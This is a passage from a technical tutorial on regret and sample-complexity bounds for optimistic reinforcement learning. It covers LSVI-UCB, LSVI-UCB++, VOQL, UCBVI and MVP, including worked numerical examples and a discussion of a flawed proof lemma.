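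The weights that remain plausible form an ellipsoid around ŵ, the set of all w with (w−ŵ)ᵀΛ(w−ŵ) ≤ β². For the second row, the ellipsoid extends 0.14β from its centre in the direction (1, 1) and β in the direction (1, −1). Hu, Chen and Huang (2022) point out in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that φᵀŵ plus the bonus is the largest value of φᵀw over all w in the ellipsoid. The learner therefore scores each action using the plausible weights that give it the highest value, as in the bandit rule but with an ellipsoid in place of an interval.

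### Why the error is at most zero

Let w̄ be the true weights for the current target, so that rₕ + PₕV̂ₕ₊₁ = φᵀw̄. Each observed target equals φᵢᵀw̄ plus the noise

εᵢ = V̂ₕ₊₁(sᵢ′) − (PₕV̂ₕ₊₁)(sᵢ,aᵢ).

Substituting this into the formula for ŵ, and using Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ = Λ − λI, gives

φᵀŵ − φᵀw̄ = φᵀΛ⁻¹Σᵢφᵢεᵢ − λ·φᵀΛ⁻¹w̄.

The first term comes from the randomness of the transitions. The second is the regularisation bias, which arises because the penalty pulls the fitted weights towards zero. For any vector x, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds |φᵀΛ⁻¹x| by the width at φ times √(xᵀΛ⁻¹x). Both errors are therefore at most the width times a factor that does not depend on φ. For the bias, this factor is at most √λ·|w̄|, which the scaling of the features limits to 2H√d when λ = 1.

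For the noise, Jin and colleagues use a bound that Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved for linear bandits in 2011. Suppose each εᵢ has mean zero given everything before it, and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then, with probability at least 1−δ and for all numbers of observations n at once,

(Σφᵢεᵢ)ᵀΛ⁻¹(Σφᵢεᵢ) ≤ 2σ²·log( √(det Λ / det λI) / δ ).

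For λ = 1, the right side is at most σ²·[ d·log(1+n) + 2·log(1/δ) ]. The bound is called self-normalised because Λ, which is used to measure the size of the sum on the left, is built from the same features as the sum. With a single feature that always equals 1, the left side is (Σεᵢ)²/(n+1), and the bound is close to Hoeffding's inequality with an extra log(1+n) term. The bound still holds when the learner chooses its actions based on earlier results.

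If β is at least the noise factor plus the bias factor, the regression misses rₕ + PₕV̂ₕ₊₁ by at most the bonus, in either direction. Without clipping, this gives

−2β·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) ≤ ιₕ ≤ 0.

As before, clipping at H − h + 1 keeps ι ≤ 0. Jin and colleagues clip at H at every step, so ι can be as high as 1 where the cap takes effect. Their proof still holds because it shows Q̂ ≥ Q* directly by backward induction.

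### What the covering argument costs

For a fixed function with values between 0 and H, σ is at most H/2, so the noise factor would be of order H√d. But V̂ₕ₊₁ depends on the same data, and the simple argument with V* does not work for regression. The bound therefore has to hold for every function the algorithm could produce.

All these functions have the form

V(s) = min{ maxₐ [ φ(s,a)ᵀw + √(φ(s,a)ᵀAφ(s,a)) ], H },

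where the matrix A = β²Λ⁻¹ contains the scale of the bonus. Changing w to w₁ and A to A₁ moves V by at most |w − w₁| + √|A − A₁| in any state, where |A − A₁| is the root of the summed squared differences between entries. To come within ε of every function, a finite list needs weights to within ε/2 and matrices to within ε²/4. The length N of the shortest such list, the covering number, satisfies

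log N ≤ d·log(1 + 4L/ε) + d²·log(1 + 8√d·β²/(λε²)),

where L is the largest possible length of ŵ.

A union bound over the whole list adds a log N term inside the self-normalised bound. The distance from V̂ₕ₊₁ to the nearest listed function adds at most 8k²ε²/λ in episode k, which is 8d²H² when ε = dH/k and λ = 1. The squared noise factor is then of order d²H² times a logarithm, so β has to be of order dH, up to a logarithmic factor.

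The listed functions contain the bonus, so the required size of β depends on β itself, but only through a logarithm. Jin and colleagues show that β = c·dH·√log(2dHK/δ) satisfies the requirement for a large enough constant c.

For d = H = 10, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the noise factor is about 50 for a fixed function and about 1,100 under Jin and colleagues' explicit bound over the whole list. In a linear MDP, the effective number of tries is at most the number of episodes plus d, so every width is at least about 0.01. With the factor of 1,100, every bonus therefore exceeds the cap of 10 throughout the run. As with the published bonuses for UCBVI, the rate is more informative than the constants.

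With β of order dH, summing the widths using the elliptical potential lemma (next section) gives regret of order √(d³H⁴K), up to logarithms. For a table of 5 states and 2 actions with 10 steps, where d = 10, this is about 32 times the rate of MVP. The rate is higher because the analysis doesn't use the table's structure, but neither the regret bound nor the computing time depends on the number of states.

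### Mixture models, where no covering is needed

A related model avoids the list of functions altogether. In a linear mixture model, the learner knows d candidate models p₁, …, p_d of the transitions, and the true probabilities are a combination of them with unknown weights ωⱼ. For every function V,

(PₕV)(s,a) = Σⱼ ωⱼ·(pⱼV)(s,a).

The regression uses the d numbers (pⱼV̂ₕ₊₁)(s,a) as its features. These include the next-step value, and the weights are the same for every V.

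For example, suppose an action leads to a good state with probability 0.9 under the first model and 0.1 under the second, and the true weights are 0.3 and 0.7. If the learner values the good state at 5 and the alternative at 0, the features are 4.5 and 0.5, and the expected next value is 0.3·4.5 + 0.7·0.5 = 1.7. If it later lowers the good state's value to 4, the features become 3.6 and 0.4, and the same weights give an expected next value of 1.36. In a linear MDP, the features would stay the same and the learner would have to fit new weights.

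Because the weights never change, the algorithm can pair each past transition with the value function from its own episode, as in the revised algorithm of Cai and colleagues. β can then be of order H√d. In this setting, UCRL-VTR has regret of order √(d²H⁴K), smaller than LSVI-UCB's bound by a factor of √d.

However, the learner must start with candidate models and average V̂ₕ₊₁ over all next states under each of them. This averaging can take a lot of computation or even be intractable, as He, Zhao and colleagues (2023) note in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*. LSVI-UCB evaluates V̂ₕ₊₁ only at next states that the learner has seen.

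### How LSVI-UCB++ removes the loss

In 2019, Jin and colleagues wrote that the best possible dependence on d was unclear. Two years later, Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári proved that every algorithm has regret of at least order d√(H³K) on some linear MDP. LSVI-UCB's bound is larger by a factor of √(dH). LSVI-UCB++, an algorithm by He and colleagues, closes this gap for large K.

**Weighted regression** removes the factor √H. The learner divides the squared error of each past transition by σ̄ᵢ², an upper estimate of the variance of its next-step value, so a transition with σ̄ᵢ = 5 counts one twenty-fifth as much as one with σ̄ᵢ = 1. The noise divided by σ̄ᵢ has variance at most 1, and a Bernstein version of the self-normalised bound then allows β of order √d. H still affects the bonus because the matrix in the width now sums φᵢφᵢᵀ/σ̄ᵢ², which grows more slowly where outcomes vary more. But the variances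 over an episode sum to order H² rather than H³, as the previous section showed for tables. The Bernstein bound also includes the largest single noise term, so the algorithm keeps σ̄ᵢ above a floor that is higher where the learner has little data.

Removing the factor of √d from β requires avoiding a covering argument for V̂ₕ₊₁ as a whole. The proof therefore splits V̂ₕ₊₁ into V*ₕ₊₁ and the remainder V̂ₕ₊₁ − V*ₕ₊₁. V*ₕ₊₁ does not depend on the data, so it needs no cover. The remainder does need one, but it shrinks as the learner improves. If its variance is small enough, even a large cover adds little to β.

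To choose the weights, the learner needs an upper bound on the remainder's variance, which depends on the unknown V*. It therefore computes a **pessimistic estimate** of V*, written V̌, by the same kind of regression with a bonus subtracted. Since V̌ ≤ V* ≤ V̂ ≤ H, the remainder's variance is at most H times the expected value of V̂ − V̌ at the next state, which the learner can estimate.

This limit has to hold in later episodes too. The learner fixes σ̄ᵢ in episode i but reuses the transition from that episode in every later regression, with later versions of V̂. He and colleagues take the minimum of each new estimate and the previous one, as UCBVI does, so that V̂ never increases. But a minimum over K estimates belongs to a class of functions whose log N is K times as large, which would make the bound too loose to be useful.

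The solution is to use **rarely changed value functions**, which the algorithm updates only when the determinant of the data matrix for some step has doubled since the last update. There are at most about dH·log(1+K/λ) updates, or a few thousand in a million episodes when d = H = 10. Each estimate contributes order d² to log N, so the total is of order d³H. He and colleagues inflate σ̄ᵢ² until the remainder's variance is at most 1/(d³H) of it, which cancels the d³H from log N. Having fewer updates also makes the total computing time grow in proportion to K instead of K².

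The regret of LSVI-UCB++ is of order d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸, up to logarithmic factors. The second term does not grow with K, but it is 10¹⁵ when d = H = 10. For these values, ignoring constants and logarithms, LSVI-UCB has the smaller bound for roughly the first 10²³ episodes.

### A proof that failed

Hu and colleagues had already published the rate d√(H³K) in 2022, for an algorithm called LSVI-UCB⁺. It also used weighted regression and split V̂ into V* and a remainder. The same difficulty arose in its analysis, because variance limits from episode i had to remain valid for every later V̂.

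Their solution was a second, over-optimistic estimate with larger bonuses, written V⁺ here. One lemma stated that V⁺ from episode i is at least V̂ from any later episode j, in every state and at every step. If this holds, V⁺ᵢ − V* is at least V̂ⱼ − V*, and a variance limit computed from V⁺ᵢ covers the remainders in all later episodes.

The proof of the lemma used backward induction over the steps. It assumed V⁺ᵢ ≥ V̂ⱼ at step h+1 and compared the two estimates at step h, which led to the difference between the predicted next-step values of V⁺ᵢ and V̂ⱼ. The proof took this difference to be non-negative because V⁺ᵢ ≥ V̂ⱼ. That inference is valid for expectations under the true probabilities, but these predictions came from regressions, which can give some past transitions negative weight, so the difference can be negative even when V⁺ᵢ ≥ V̂ⱼ.

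The order can reverse even in a small example. Suppose the first feature leads to state x, and the second leads to y or z with equal probability. The learner has taken action a, with features (½, ½), four times and reached x twice and y twice. It has taken action b, with features (0, 1), twice and reached y once and z once. It has never taken action c, with features (1, 0). Since (1, 0) = 2·(½, ½) − (0, 1), the fitted value of c is twice the average for a minus the average for b, if we ignore the small penalty.

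If all three states have value 1, the prediction for c is 2·1 − 1 = 1. Raising the value of z to 3 raises the average for b to 2 and leaves the average for a at 1, so the prediction for c falls to 2·1 − 2 = 0. The second value function is at least as high as the first in every state, but it gives a lower prediction for c.

Without the lemma, a later V̂ might exceed V⁺ᵢ somewhere. Some weights σ̄ᵢ would then be too small, and a β of order √d might not cover the noise, so neither optimism nor the regret bound would follow. The error left the rate unproved for this algorithm.

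Two groups found the gap independently. He et al. dropped V⁺ and used the running minimum with rare updates, which makes V̂ non-increasing by construction. They report that Hu et al. have since fixed their paper in the same way.

Agarwal, Jin and Zhang (2022), in *VOQL*, conclude that changing the analysis alone cannot rescue the original induction, so they changed the algorithm. They keep an over-optimistic estimate but fit it by unweighted regression, so that its validity does not depend on the variance limits it is meant to support. They also give it two kinds of bonus. Let b⁺ cover the error of this regression and b the error of the ordinary optimistic one. Leaving clipping aside, the over-optimistic estimate is its regression prediction plus b⁺ + 2b. For j ≥ i, the induction then reads

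Q⁺ᵢ ≥ r + PV⁺ᵢ + 2bᵢ ≥ r + PV̂ⱼ + 2bⱼ ≥ Q̂ⱼ.

The first inequality holds because b⁺ bounds the regression error. The second uses the induction hypothesis under the true P, where it is valid, and the fact that b never increases. The third holds because Q̂ⱼ exceeds r + PV̂ⱼ by at most twice its bonus.

In Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm, the learner normally acts greedily on Q̂. Once it visits a state where V⁺ exceeds V̂ by more than a set threshold, it acts greedily on Q⁺ for the rest of the episode, which collects data where V⁺ is too high. Its actions therefore depend on the states it has already visited in the episode, not just the current one.

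The table compares the rates for rewards between 0 and 1 per step, omitting logarithmic factors. Agarwal and colleagues assume a total reward of at most 1, so their bound appears here multiplied by H.

| Algorithm | Model | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | Linear MDP | √(d³H⁴K) |
| LSVI-UCB++ | Linear MDP | d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸ |
| VOQL | Linear MDP | d√(H³K) + d⁶H⁶ |
| UCRL-VTR | Linear mixture | √(d²H⁴K) |
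| Lower bound | Both | d√(H³K) |

To find this kind of gap, a reader can look for each step where a proof goes from V ≥ V′ to the claim that one prediction is at least as large as another, and check which operator produced the predictions. True transition probabilities preserve the order, and so do observed frequencies if both predictions use the same ones. Regression does not always preserve it, and the order can also fail when the two predictions use estimates from different episodes. A reader can test an operator numerically by holding the data fixed, raising one next-step value and checking whether any prediction falls.

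The assumptions behind each bound also need checking. Weights that the learner fixes in one episode must remain valid for functions it computes later, which requires a separate proof. If optimism depends on the variance limits and those limits depend on optimism, the induction must be ordered to avoid circular reasoning. In the proof by He and colleagues, optimism at step h+1 establishes the variance limits at step h, which then establish optimism at step h.

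### When a bonus breaks linearity

All of this relies on rₕ + PₕV̂ₕ₊₁ being linear in the features. A linear MDP guarantees this for every function V̂ₕ₊₁, but that is a strong assumption. A weaker and more natural assumption is linear Bellman completeness, which requires that for every linear Q-function at step h+1, with V its maximum over actions, rₕ + PₕV is linear at step h. Without a bonus, the function that regression estimates is then always linear. But V̂ₕ₊₁ includes a bonus, and √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is not linear in φ, so completeness does not guarantee that rₕ + PₕV̂ₕ₊₁ is linear.

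Suppose the second and last step has three states, x, y and z, with one action each and features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), respectively. At the first step, action a leads to x or y with equal probability, and action b always leads to z. Both actions have features (½, ½) and no reward. For any weights (w₁, w₂) at the second step, both are worth ½w₁ + ½w₂, so linear Bellman completeness holds. The process is not a linear MDP, because a and b have the same features but different transition probabilities.

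Suppose the learner takes b in 98 episodes. The second row of the width table gives a bonus of 0.71β in x and y but 0.10β in z. The true expectation of V̂ at the next step is therefore about 0.61β higher for a than for b, and no function of the features can fit both. The regression has data only from b, so it predicts the lower value for a as well. Adding the first-step bonus of 0.10β still leaves ι(a) at about +0.51β. More episodes with b increase ι(a), because the bonuses at z and at the first step keep shrinking while those at x and y hardly change. Q̂ happens to remain above Q* in this example, but the argument that guaranteed this no longer applies.

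Jin and colleagues note that their proof needs PₕV to be linear only for functions V that the algorithm can produce, including the bonus, maximum and clipping. Wang and colleagues call this kind of condition optimistic closure. It is weaker than assuming a linear MDP, but harder to check than completeness because it depends on the form of the bonus as well as the environment. For non-linear function classes, Agarwal and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the class can closely approximate r + PV for every bounded V, as well as the corresponding second moment, which they need for the variances. Algorithms that are optimistic only at the starting state avoid the problem because they don't need the bonus, but they require a lot of computation.

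A process that is only nearly linear causes smaller errors. For rewards and transition probabilities within ζ of linear ones, with the transition error measured in total variation, Jin and colleagues increase β with each episode and prove Q̂ₕ ≥ Qₕ* − 4H(H−h+1)ζ. For H = 10 and ζ = 0.001, the estimates at the first step can fall below the optimal values by at most 0.4. The regret bound gains a term of order ζdH²K, which for d = 10 is about 1 per episode, where the maximum possible regret is 10. This per-episode amount does not shrink with more data, because a linear model still cannot fit the process exactly.

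## Bounding the error from below and adding up the regret

If a learner leaves every estimate at the cap of H − h + 1, then ι = rₕ − 1, which is never positive. But this learner learns nothing, and its regret can grow in proportion to K. A regret bound therefore also needs a limit on how far below zero ι falls at the states and actions the learner visits, and a way to add up these overestimates over the whole run.

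### The lower side of the confidence bound

Suppose that on the good event the bonus covers the error for V̂ in both directions, so that |(Pₕ − P̂ₕ)V̂ₕ₊₁| ≤ Γₕ. The inequality (Pₕ − P̂ₕ)V̂ₕ₊₁ ≤ Γₕ gave ι ≤ 0. The inequality in the other direction gives

ιₕ = (Pₕ − P̂ₕ)V̂ₕ₊₁ − Γₕ ≥ −Γₕ − Γₕ = −2Γₕ.

One Γ is the bonus that the learner adds, and the other is the most that lucky data can have inflated the estimate before that. For example, suppose an action leads with equal probability to two states that the learner values at 1 and 0, and the bonus is 0.1. If the learner has reached the better state in 60 per cent of its tries, its estimate is 0.7 and ι is −0.2. At 50 per cent, ι is −0.1, and at 40 per cent it is zero.

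If the bonus is c times the confidence bound Γ, then −ι ≤ (c+1)Γ, so an oversized c raises the regret bound almost in proportion.

For a greedy learner with ι ≤ 0, the policy term and the best-path error in the exact regret formula are both at most zero, which leaves

Regret(K) ≤ 2 · Σₖ Σₕ Γₕᵏ(sₕᵏ,aₕᵏ) + M.

Only bonuses on the learner's own path appear here. The martingale M is smaller than in the general case, because a greedy learner does not draw its actions at random. Each of its HK terms lies in an interval of length at most 2H, so the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives

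M ≤ H·√( 2HK·log(1/δ) )

with probability at least 1−δ. For H = 10, a million episodes and δ = 0.05, this is about 77,000, compared with 265,000 for a learner that also randomises its actions.

### The counting argument

When states can be counted, the bonuses shrink like 1/√n. Take one step h and one state-action pair, and let N be the number of times the learner visits the pair at that step during the run. The visits contribute at most

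1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N ≤ 2√N.

For N = 10,000 the sum is less than 200. The visits to all pairs at step h add up to K, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum of 2√N over the SA pairs to 2√(SAK). Adding the H steps gives the bound that Jamieson uses for UCBVI:

Σₖ Σₕ 1/√n ≤ 2H√(SAK).

The bonus formula does not apply on the first visit to a pair, because n is still zero. Each first visit adds at most H to the overestimation, and there are at most SAH first visits, so together they add at most SAH².

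The bound is tight only if the learner spreads its visits evenly over all state-action pairs. If it always visits the same pair at each step, the sum is about 2H√K. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is a tenth of the worst case.

If the learner can pool its counts over all steps, the SA state-action pairs share HK visits, and the sum is at most of order √(SAHK). This is why the rates of Azar and colleagues are smaller than those given here by a factor of √H.

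### The leftover from a bonus for V*

Write L for log(2/δ′), where δ′ is the failure probability of a single bound. With the Hoeffding bonus H√(L/(2n)), the counting argument gives

2ΣΓ ≤ H²·√( 8L·SAK ).

This bonus, however, covers only the error for V*. The overestimation is then

−ιₕ = Γₕ + (P̂ₕ − Pₕ)Vₕ₊₁* + (P̂ₕ − Pₕ)(V̂ₕ₊₁ − Vₕ₊₁*),

where the first two terms add up to at most 2Γₕ. The third, the leftover, needs its own bound. Covering every possible value function would work, but it gives regret of order H²S√(AK).

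A better bound uses the fact that the leftover vanishes as V̂ approaches V*. Let f be V̂ₕ₊₁ − Vₕ₊₁*, which lies between 0 and H because the estimates are optimistic. Jamieson applies Bernstein's inequality to the observed frequency of each next state separately. With probability p, that frequency misses by at most √(2pL/n) plus a term of order L/n, once L allows for the S extra bounds per pair. Multiplying by f, adding over next states and using f² ≤ Hf gives

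|(P̂ₕ − Pₕ)f| ≤ √( 2HSL·(Pₕf) / n ) + a term of order HSL/n.

The square root is the geometric mean of Pₕf/H and 2H²SL/n, so it is at most half their sum. There is enough room left to absorb the last term, and the result is

|(P̂ₕ − Pₕ)f| ≤ (Pₕf)/H + 2H²SL/n.

Part of the leftover is thus a small fraction of the overestimation at the next step, and the rest shrinks like 1/n, faster than the bonus. As before, let Gₕ be V̂ₕ − Vₕ^π̂, the amount by which the learner overrates its own policy. Since V* is at least V^π̂, f is at most Gₕ₊₁, so along the learner's path

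Gₕ ≤ 2Γₕ + 2H²SL/n + (1 + 1/H)·PₕGₕ₊₁.

Over H steps, the factor 1 + 1/H multiplies earlier contributions by less than e, as it did in Q-learning. The 1/n terms form a harmonic series for each pair and step, and they add up to at most 2SAH·log K. With explicit constants, Jamieson's bound is

H²·√( 8e²·SAK·log(2HSAK/δ) ) + 4e·H³S²A·log K·log(2HS²AK/δ),

which is of order H²√(SAK) + H³S²A up to logarithms. Jamieson's slides describe the leading term as matching the lower bound, but the lower bound for transition probabilities that differ between steps is of order √(SAH³K), which is smaller by a factor of √H.

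### A worked number

Take S = 20, A = 5 and H = 10, and a Hoeffding bonus with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per bound. The bonus is 26.9/√n, so 2ΣΓ is at most

2 · 26.9 · 2 · 10 · √(100K) ≈ 10,800·√K.

No learner can lose more than 10K in K episodes, and the regret bound falls below this only after some 1.2 million episodes. After 100 million episodes, the bound limits the average loss to about 1.1 per episode. Reducing that limit to 0.1 takes nearly 12 billion episodes. The martingale term adds only about 77√K.

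These figures are too favourable because they omit the leftover term and allow each confidence bound a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. That probability is too large after 1.2 million episodes, when the proof relies on more than a billion bounds. A bonus that covers every value function, with a total failure probability of 5 per cent, gives a regret bound of about 17,800√K, which falls below 10K after about 3.2 million episodes. Jamieson's sharper bound takes about 1.8 billion episodes to fall below 10K because its lower-order term is so large. The sharper bound has a smaller leading term than the cruder one only when there are roughly 300 states or more.

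Such a bound gives a rough idea of how the data requirement grows in the worst case. With regret of order H²√(SAK), halving the average loss takes four times as many episodes. Keeping the same absolute average loss takes twice as many episodes if the number of actions doubles, and 16 times as many if the length of an episode doubles. The bound does not predict the regret on a particular problem or rank two algorithms, as the experiments with UCBVI and MVP showed, and a practitioner cannot use it to decide how long to train.

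The actual regret is usually much lower than the bound because the proof makes worst-case assumptions. It assumes that visits are spread evenly and that estimates lie at the far end of their confidence intervals, and it counts every overestimate as regret. If a learner overestimates the best action by 2Γ and takes it, that choice adds no regret, but the proof still counts 2Γ.

The learner can avoid the assumption about visits by adding up 2ΣΓ after the run instead of using the counting argument, since it computes the bonus at every state and action it visits. If the bonus covers V̂, this sum plus the bound on M is an upper bound on the regret of that run.

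### The elliptical potential lemma

With linear features there are no counts, and the bonus is β times the width w = √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). The elliptical potential lemma replaces the counting argument. Fix a step, set λ = 1, and let wₖ be the width at the features φₖ that the learner meets in episode k, computed from the earlier episodes. If every φₖ has length at most 1, then

Σₖ wₖ² ≤ 2d·log(1 + K/d).

The proof follows the determinant of Λ, which starts at 1. Adding φₖφₖᵀ to Λₖ gives

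det Λₖ₊₁ = det Λₖ · (1 + wₖ²).

This follows from the factorization Λₖ₊₁ = Λₖ^(1/2)·(I + uuᵀ)·Λₖ^(1/2), where u = Λₖ^(−1/2)φₖ has length wₖ. The matrix I + uuᵀ stretches vectors along u by a factor of 1 + wₖ² and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged, so after K episodes the determinant is the product of all the factors 1 + wₖ².

The determinant cannot become too large. It is the product of the d eigenvalues of Λ, and their sum is at most d + K, because each observation adds at most 1. A product of d positive numbers with a given sum is largest when they are all equal, so the determinant is at most (1 + K/d)^d. Taking logarithms gives

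Σₖ log(1 + wₖ²) ≤ d·log(1 + K/d).

Each wₖ² is at most 1, and x ≤ 2·log(1+x) for x between 0 and 1, which completes the proof.

With two features, for example, the action (1, 0) has width 1 on its first try, which raises det Λ from 1 to 2. On its second try, its squared width is ½, and det Λ rises to 3. Trying (0, 1) next, with width 1, doubles det Λ to 6. For a fixed β, the volume of the ellipsoid of plausible weights is proportional to 1/√(det Λ), so trying an action with a large width always shrinks the ellipsoid substantially. For d = 10 and 10,000 episodes, the squared widths add up to at most 138, so the width exceeds ½ in at most 552 episodes.

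The regret bound needs the sum of the widths themselves. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σₖ wₖ ≤ √( K·Σₖ wₖ² ) ≤ √( 2dK·log(1 + K/d) ).

Over H steps, the bonuses on the path therefore satisfy

2ΣΓ ≤ 2βH·√( 2dK·log(1 + K/d) ).

For LSVI-UCB, β is of order dH, which gives regret of order √(d³H⁴K) up to logarithmic factors. For linear mixture models, β is of order H√d, and the same sum gives √(d²H⁴K). If each state-action pair has its own feature, wₖ² is 1/(n+1), and the lemma reduces to the harmonic series used in the tabular case.

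### The total-variance argument

A Bernstein bonus improves on the rate H²√(SAK). Its leading term is proportional to √(Var/n), where Var is the estimated variance of the next-step value, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the variances from the counts:

Σₖ Σₕ √(Var/n) ≤ √( ΣₖΣₕ Var · ΣₖΣₕ 1/n ).

The sum of 1/n is at most 2SAH·log K. If every variance were H²/4, the sum of the variances would be H³K/4 and the bound would again be of order H²√(SAK). But as shown earlier, the variances under a fixed policy add up to at most H²/4 per episode on average. The sum over K episodes is then of order H²K, and the regret is of order

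√( H²K · SAH ) = √(SAH³K).

For H = 10, this lowers the regret by a factor of about 3.2 and the number of episodes needed for a given average loss by a factor of 10.

The limit of H²/4 does not apply directly to the bonus, because the bonus contains the variance of V̂, while the limit is for V^π̂, the value function of the policy the learner is following. The argument for the limit does not work for V* either. Along the learner's path, rₕ + Vₕ₊₁*(sₕ₊₁) − Vₕ*(sₕ) has a negative mean whenever the learner takes a suboptimal action, so the variances need not add up to the variance of the total reward.

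Since V̂ is at least V^π̂, replacing one with the other raises the variance under the true probabilities by at most 2H·Pₕ(V̂ₕ₊₁ − Vₕ₊₁^π̂). If U bounds the total overestimation at each step, summed over all episodes, the variances increase by at most about 2H²U in total. The bound on U then contains U itself:

U ≤ C·√( SAH·(H²K + 2H²U) ),

where C stands for constants and logarithms. Solving the quadratic inequality gives

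U ≤ C·√(SAH³K) + 2C²·SAH³.

Azar and colleagues resolve the circularity this way in their setting. They also need Freedman's inequality, the martingale version of Bernstein's, to pass from the expected variances to those on the observed path. The errors in P̂ and the leftover add a larger lower-order term. Chen and colleagues state the full bound for UCBVI as √(SAH³K) + S²AH³ up to logarithms.

### From regret to one good policy

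If the expected regret is at most C√K, a policy picked at random from the run has an expected shortfall of at most C/√K. By Markov's inequality, the shortfall exceeds C/(δ√K) with probability at most δ. Chen and colleagues use this single-run version. It is simple, but the number of episodes it requires grows like 1/δ². For δ = 0.01, this bound requires 10,000·C²/ε² episodes to guarantee a shortfall of at most ε with probability at least 0.99.

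Running the algorithm several times reduces the dependence on δ to a logarithm. A run of 16C²/ε² episodes yields a policy with a shortfall of at most ε/2 with probability at least ½. Eight independent runs all fail with probability at most 1/256, which is below 0.005. The learner then tests each of the eight policies for H²/ε² episodes, up to constant and logarithmic factors, to estimate its value to within ε/4, and keeps the one with the highest average return. With probability at least 0.99, the shortfall of that policy is at most ε. The eight runs take 128C²/ε² episodes in total, and the tests usually add few by comparison because their length does not depend on the number of states or actions.

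If the learner doesn't need a single fixed policy, it can keep all K policies and draw one uniformly at random before each future episode. With a fixed starting state, the expected shortfall of this mixture is Regret(K)/K, so dividing a high-probability regret bound by K bounds the shortfall with the same probability.

The table gives the resulting sample complexities, ignoring constants and logarithms.

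| Algorithm | Regret | Episodes for an ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| UCBVI, Hoeffding bonus | H²√(SAK) + H³S²A | SAH⁴/ε² + S²AH³/ε |
| UCBVI, Bernstein bonus | √(SAH³K) + S²AH³ | SAH³/ε² + S²AH³/ε |
| MVP | √(SAH³K) | SAH³/ε² |
| LSVI-UCB | √(d³H⁴K) | d³H⁴/ε² |

For UCBVI with a Bernstein bonus, the second, lower-order term is larger than the first whenever ε exceeds 1/S. With 20 states, that means whenever ε is above 0.05. When values can be as large as 10, most accuracies of practical interest are above that threshold, so the lower-order term determines the guarantee.

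### Counting surprises instead of regret

An older line of analysis bounds the number of times the learner acts badly, rather than its regret. In 2009, Alexander Strehl, Lihong Li and Michael Littman gave it a general form, the PAC-MDP theorem ("probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes"), which applies to greedy learners with discounted rewards. At each time, some state-action pairs count as known, typically those the learner has tried at least m times.

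The theorem requires three conditions to hold together with probability at least 1−δ. The first, a slightly relaxed form of optimism, is that V̂ is at least V* − ε in every state. The second, accuracy, is that V̂ exceeds the value of the learner's policy in a modified process by at most ε. This process behaves like the true one at known state-action pairs but ends with a payoff of Q̂ at an unknown pair. The third is that visits to unknown pairs and updates of the estimates total at most ζ. The learner is then 4ε-optimal at all but order ζ/(ε(1−γ)²) time steps, up to logarithmic factors, with probability at least 1−2δ.

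The proof is short for episodes of H steps. Let p be the probability that the learner meets an unknown pair during an episode. The true and the modified process differ only if it does, and then by at most H in value. The loss in the episode is therefore at most ε from the relaxed optimism, plus ε from the accuracy condition, plus pH. If p is below ε/H, the total is less than 3ε. If p is at least ε/H, the episode has a substantial chance of a surprise, and since there are at most ζ surprises, there can be only about ζH/ε such episodes. (The discounted version has 4ε because cutting off the distant future costs another ε.)

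Each condition corresponds to a part of the regret proof, with optimism matching ι ≤ 0, accuracy matching −ι ≤ 2Γ, and the limit on surprises matching the counting argument. But treating pairs as either known or unknown wastes information. With the Hoeffding bonus of the worked example, accuracy requires 2HΓ ≤ ε, which for ε = 1 takes about 290,000 tries of each pair at each step. The argument then allows up to 290 million surprises and 2.9 billion bad episodes. In general, its limit on bad episodes is of order SAH⁶/ε³, compared with SAH⁴/ε² for the main term of the regret route.

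The PAC-MDP theorem limits the number of bad episodes in a run of any length, whereas regret of order √K allows bad episodes to continue forever, as long as they become rarer. But a limit on bad episodes gives only a weak bound on regret. If all but B/ε³ episodes lose at most ε, the regret is at most εK + HB/ε³, which grows like K^(3/4) even with the best choice of ε.

### A rate for every number of episodes

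For regret in tables, the best high-probability guarantee that covers every K comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, a modified version of MVP has regret of order at most

min{ √( SAH³K·log⁵(SAHK/δ) ), HK }.

Their proof bounds the error (P̂ₕ − Pₕ)V̂ₕ₊₁ without splitting off V*, so there is no remainder term to bound. If the episodes in which the learner updates each P̂ were fixed in advance, P̂ₕ would depend only on next states drawn at step h, and V̂ₕ₊₁ only on those drawn at later steps, so the two would be independent. Freedman's inequality could then bound the sum of all the errors. But the learner's behaviour determines the update times, so the proof takes a union bound over all possible update histories.

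Because MVP updates only when a count reaches a power of two, there are at most (4SAHK)^(SAH·log₂K + 1) histories. The logarithm of this number is of order SAH, up to logarithms in S, A, H and K. The bound for the sum contains the square root of this logarithm times the total variance. The total variance is of order H²K, so the square root is again of order √(SAH³K), and the union bound adds no more to the regret than the bonuses already do. UCBVI updates after every episode, so its number of histories grows exponentially with K and the same argument gives no useful bound.

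Zhang and colleagues compare their result with earlier algorithms that reach the optimal rate only after an initial phase. The table gives the length of this phase for four of them, with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps. UCBMQ and Q-EarlySettled-Advantage are variants of Q-learning.

| Algorithm | Initial phase, in episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| UCBVI | S³AH³ | 40 million |
| MVP, original analysis | S³AH | 400,000 |
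| UCBMQ | SAH⁵ | 10 million |
| Q-EarlySettled-Advantage | SAH⁹ | 100 billion |

These figures omit constants and logarithms, and so does the claim that the new analysis needs no initial phase. The proof by Zhang and colleagues contains the factor

4,000·(log₂K)³·log(3SAH)·log(1/δ′), with δ′ = δ/(200·SAH²K²),

under the square root. For the same example and δ = 0.05, the resulting bound is below 10K only after about 300 trillion episodes. The result settles how regret scales with S, A, H and K, but for a problem of this size the simple Hoeffding calculation gives a useful number far sooner.

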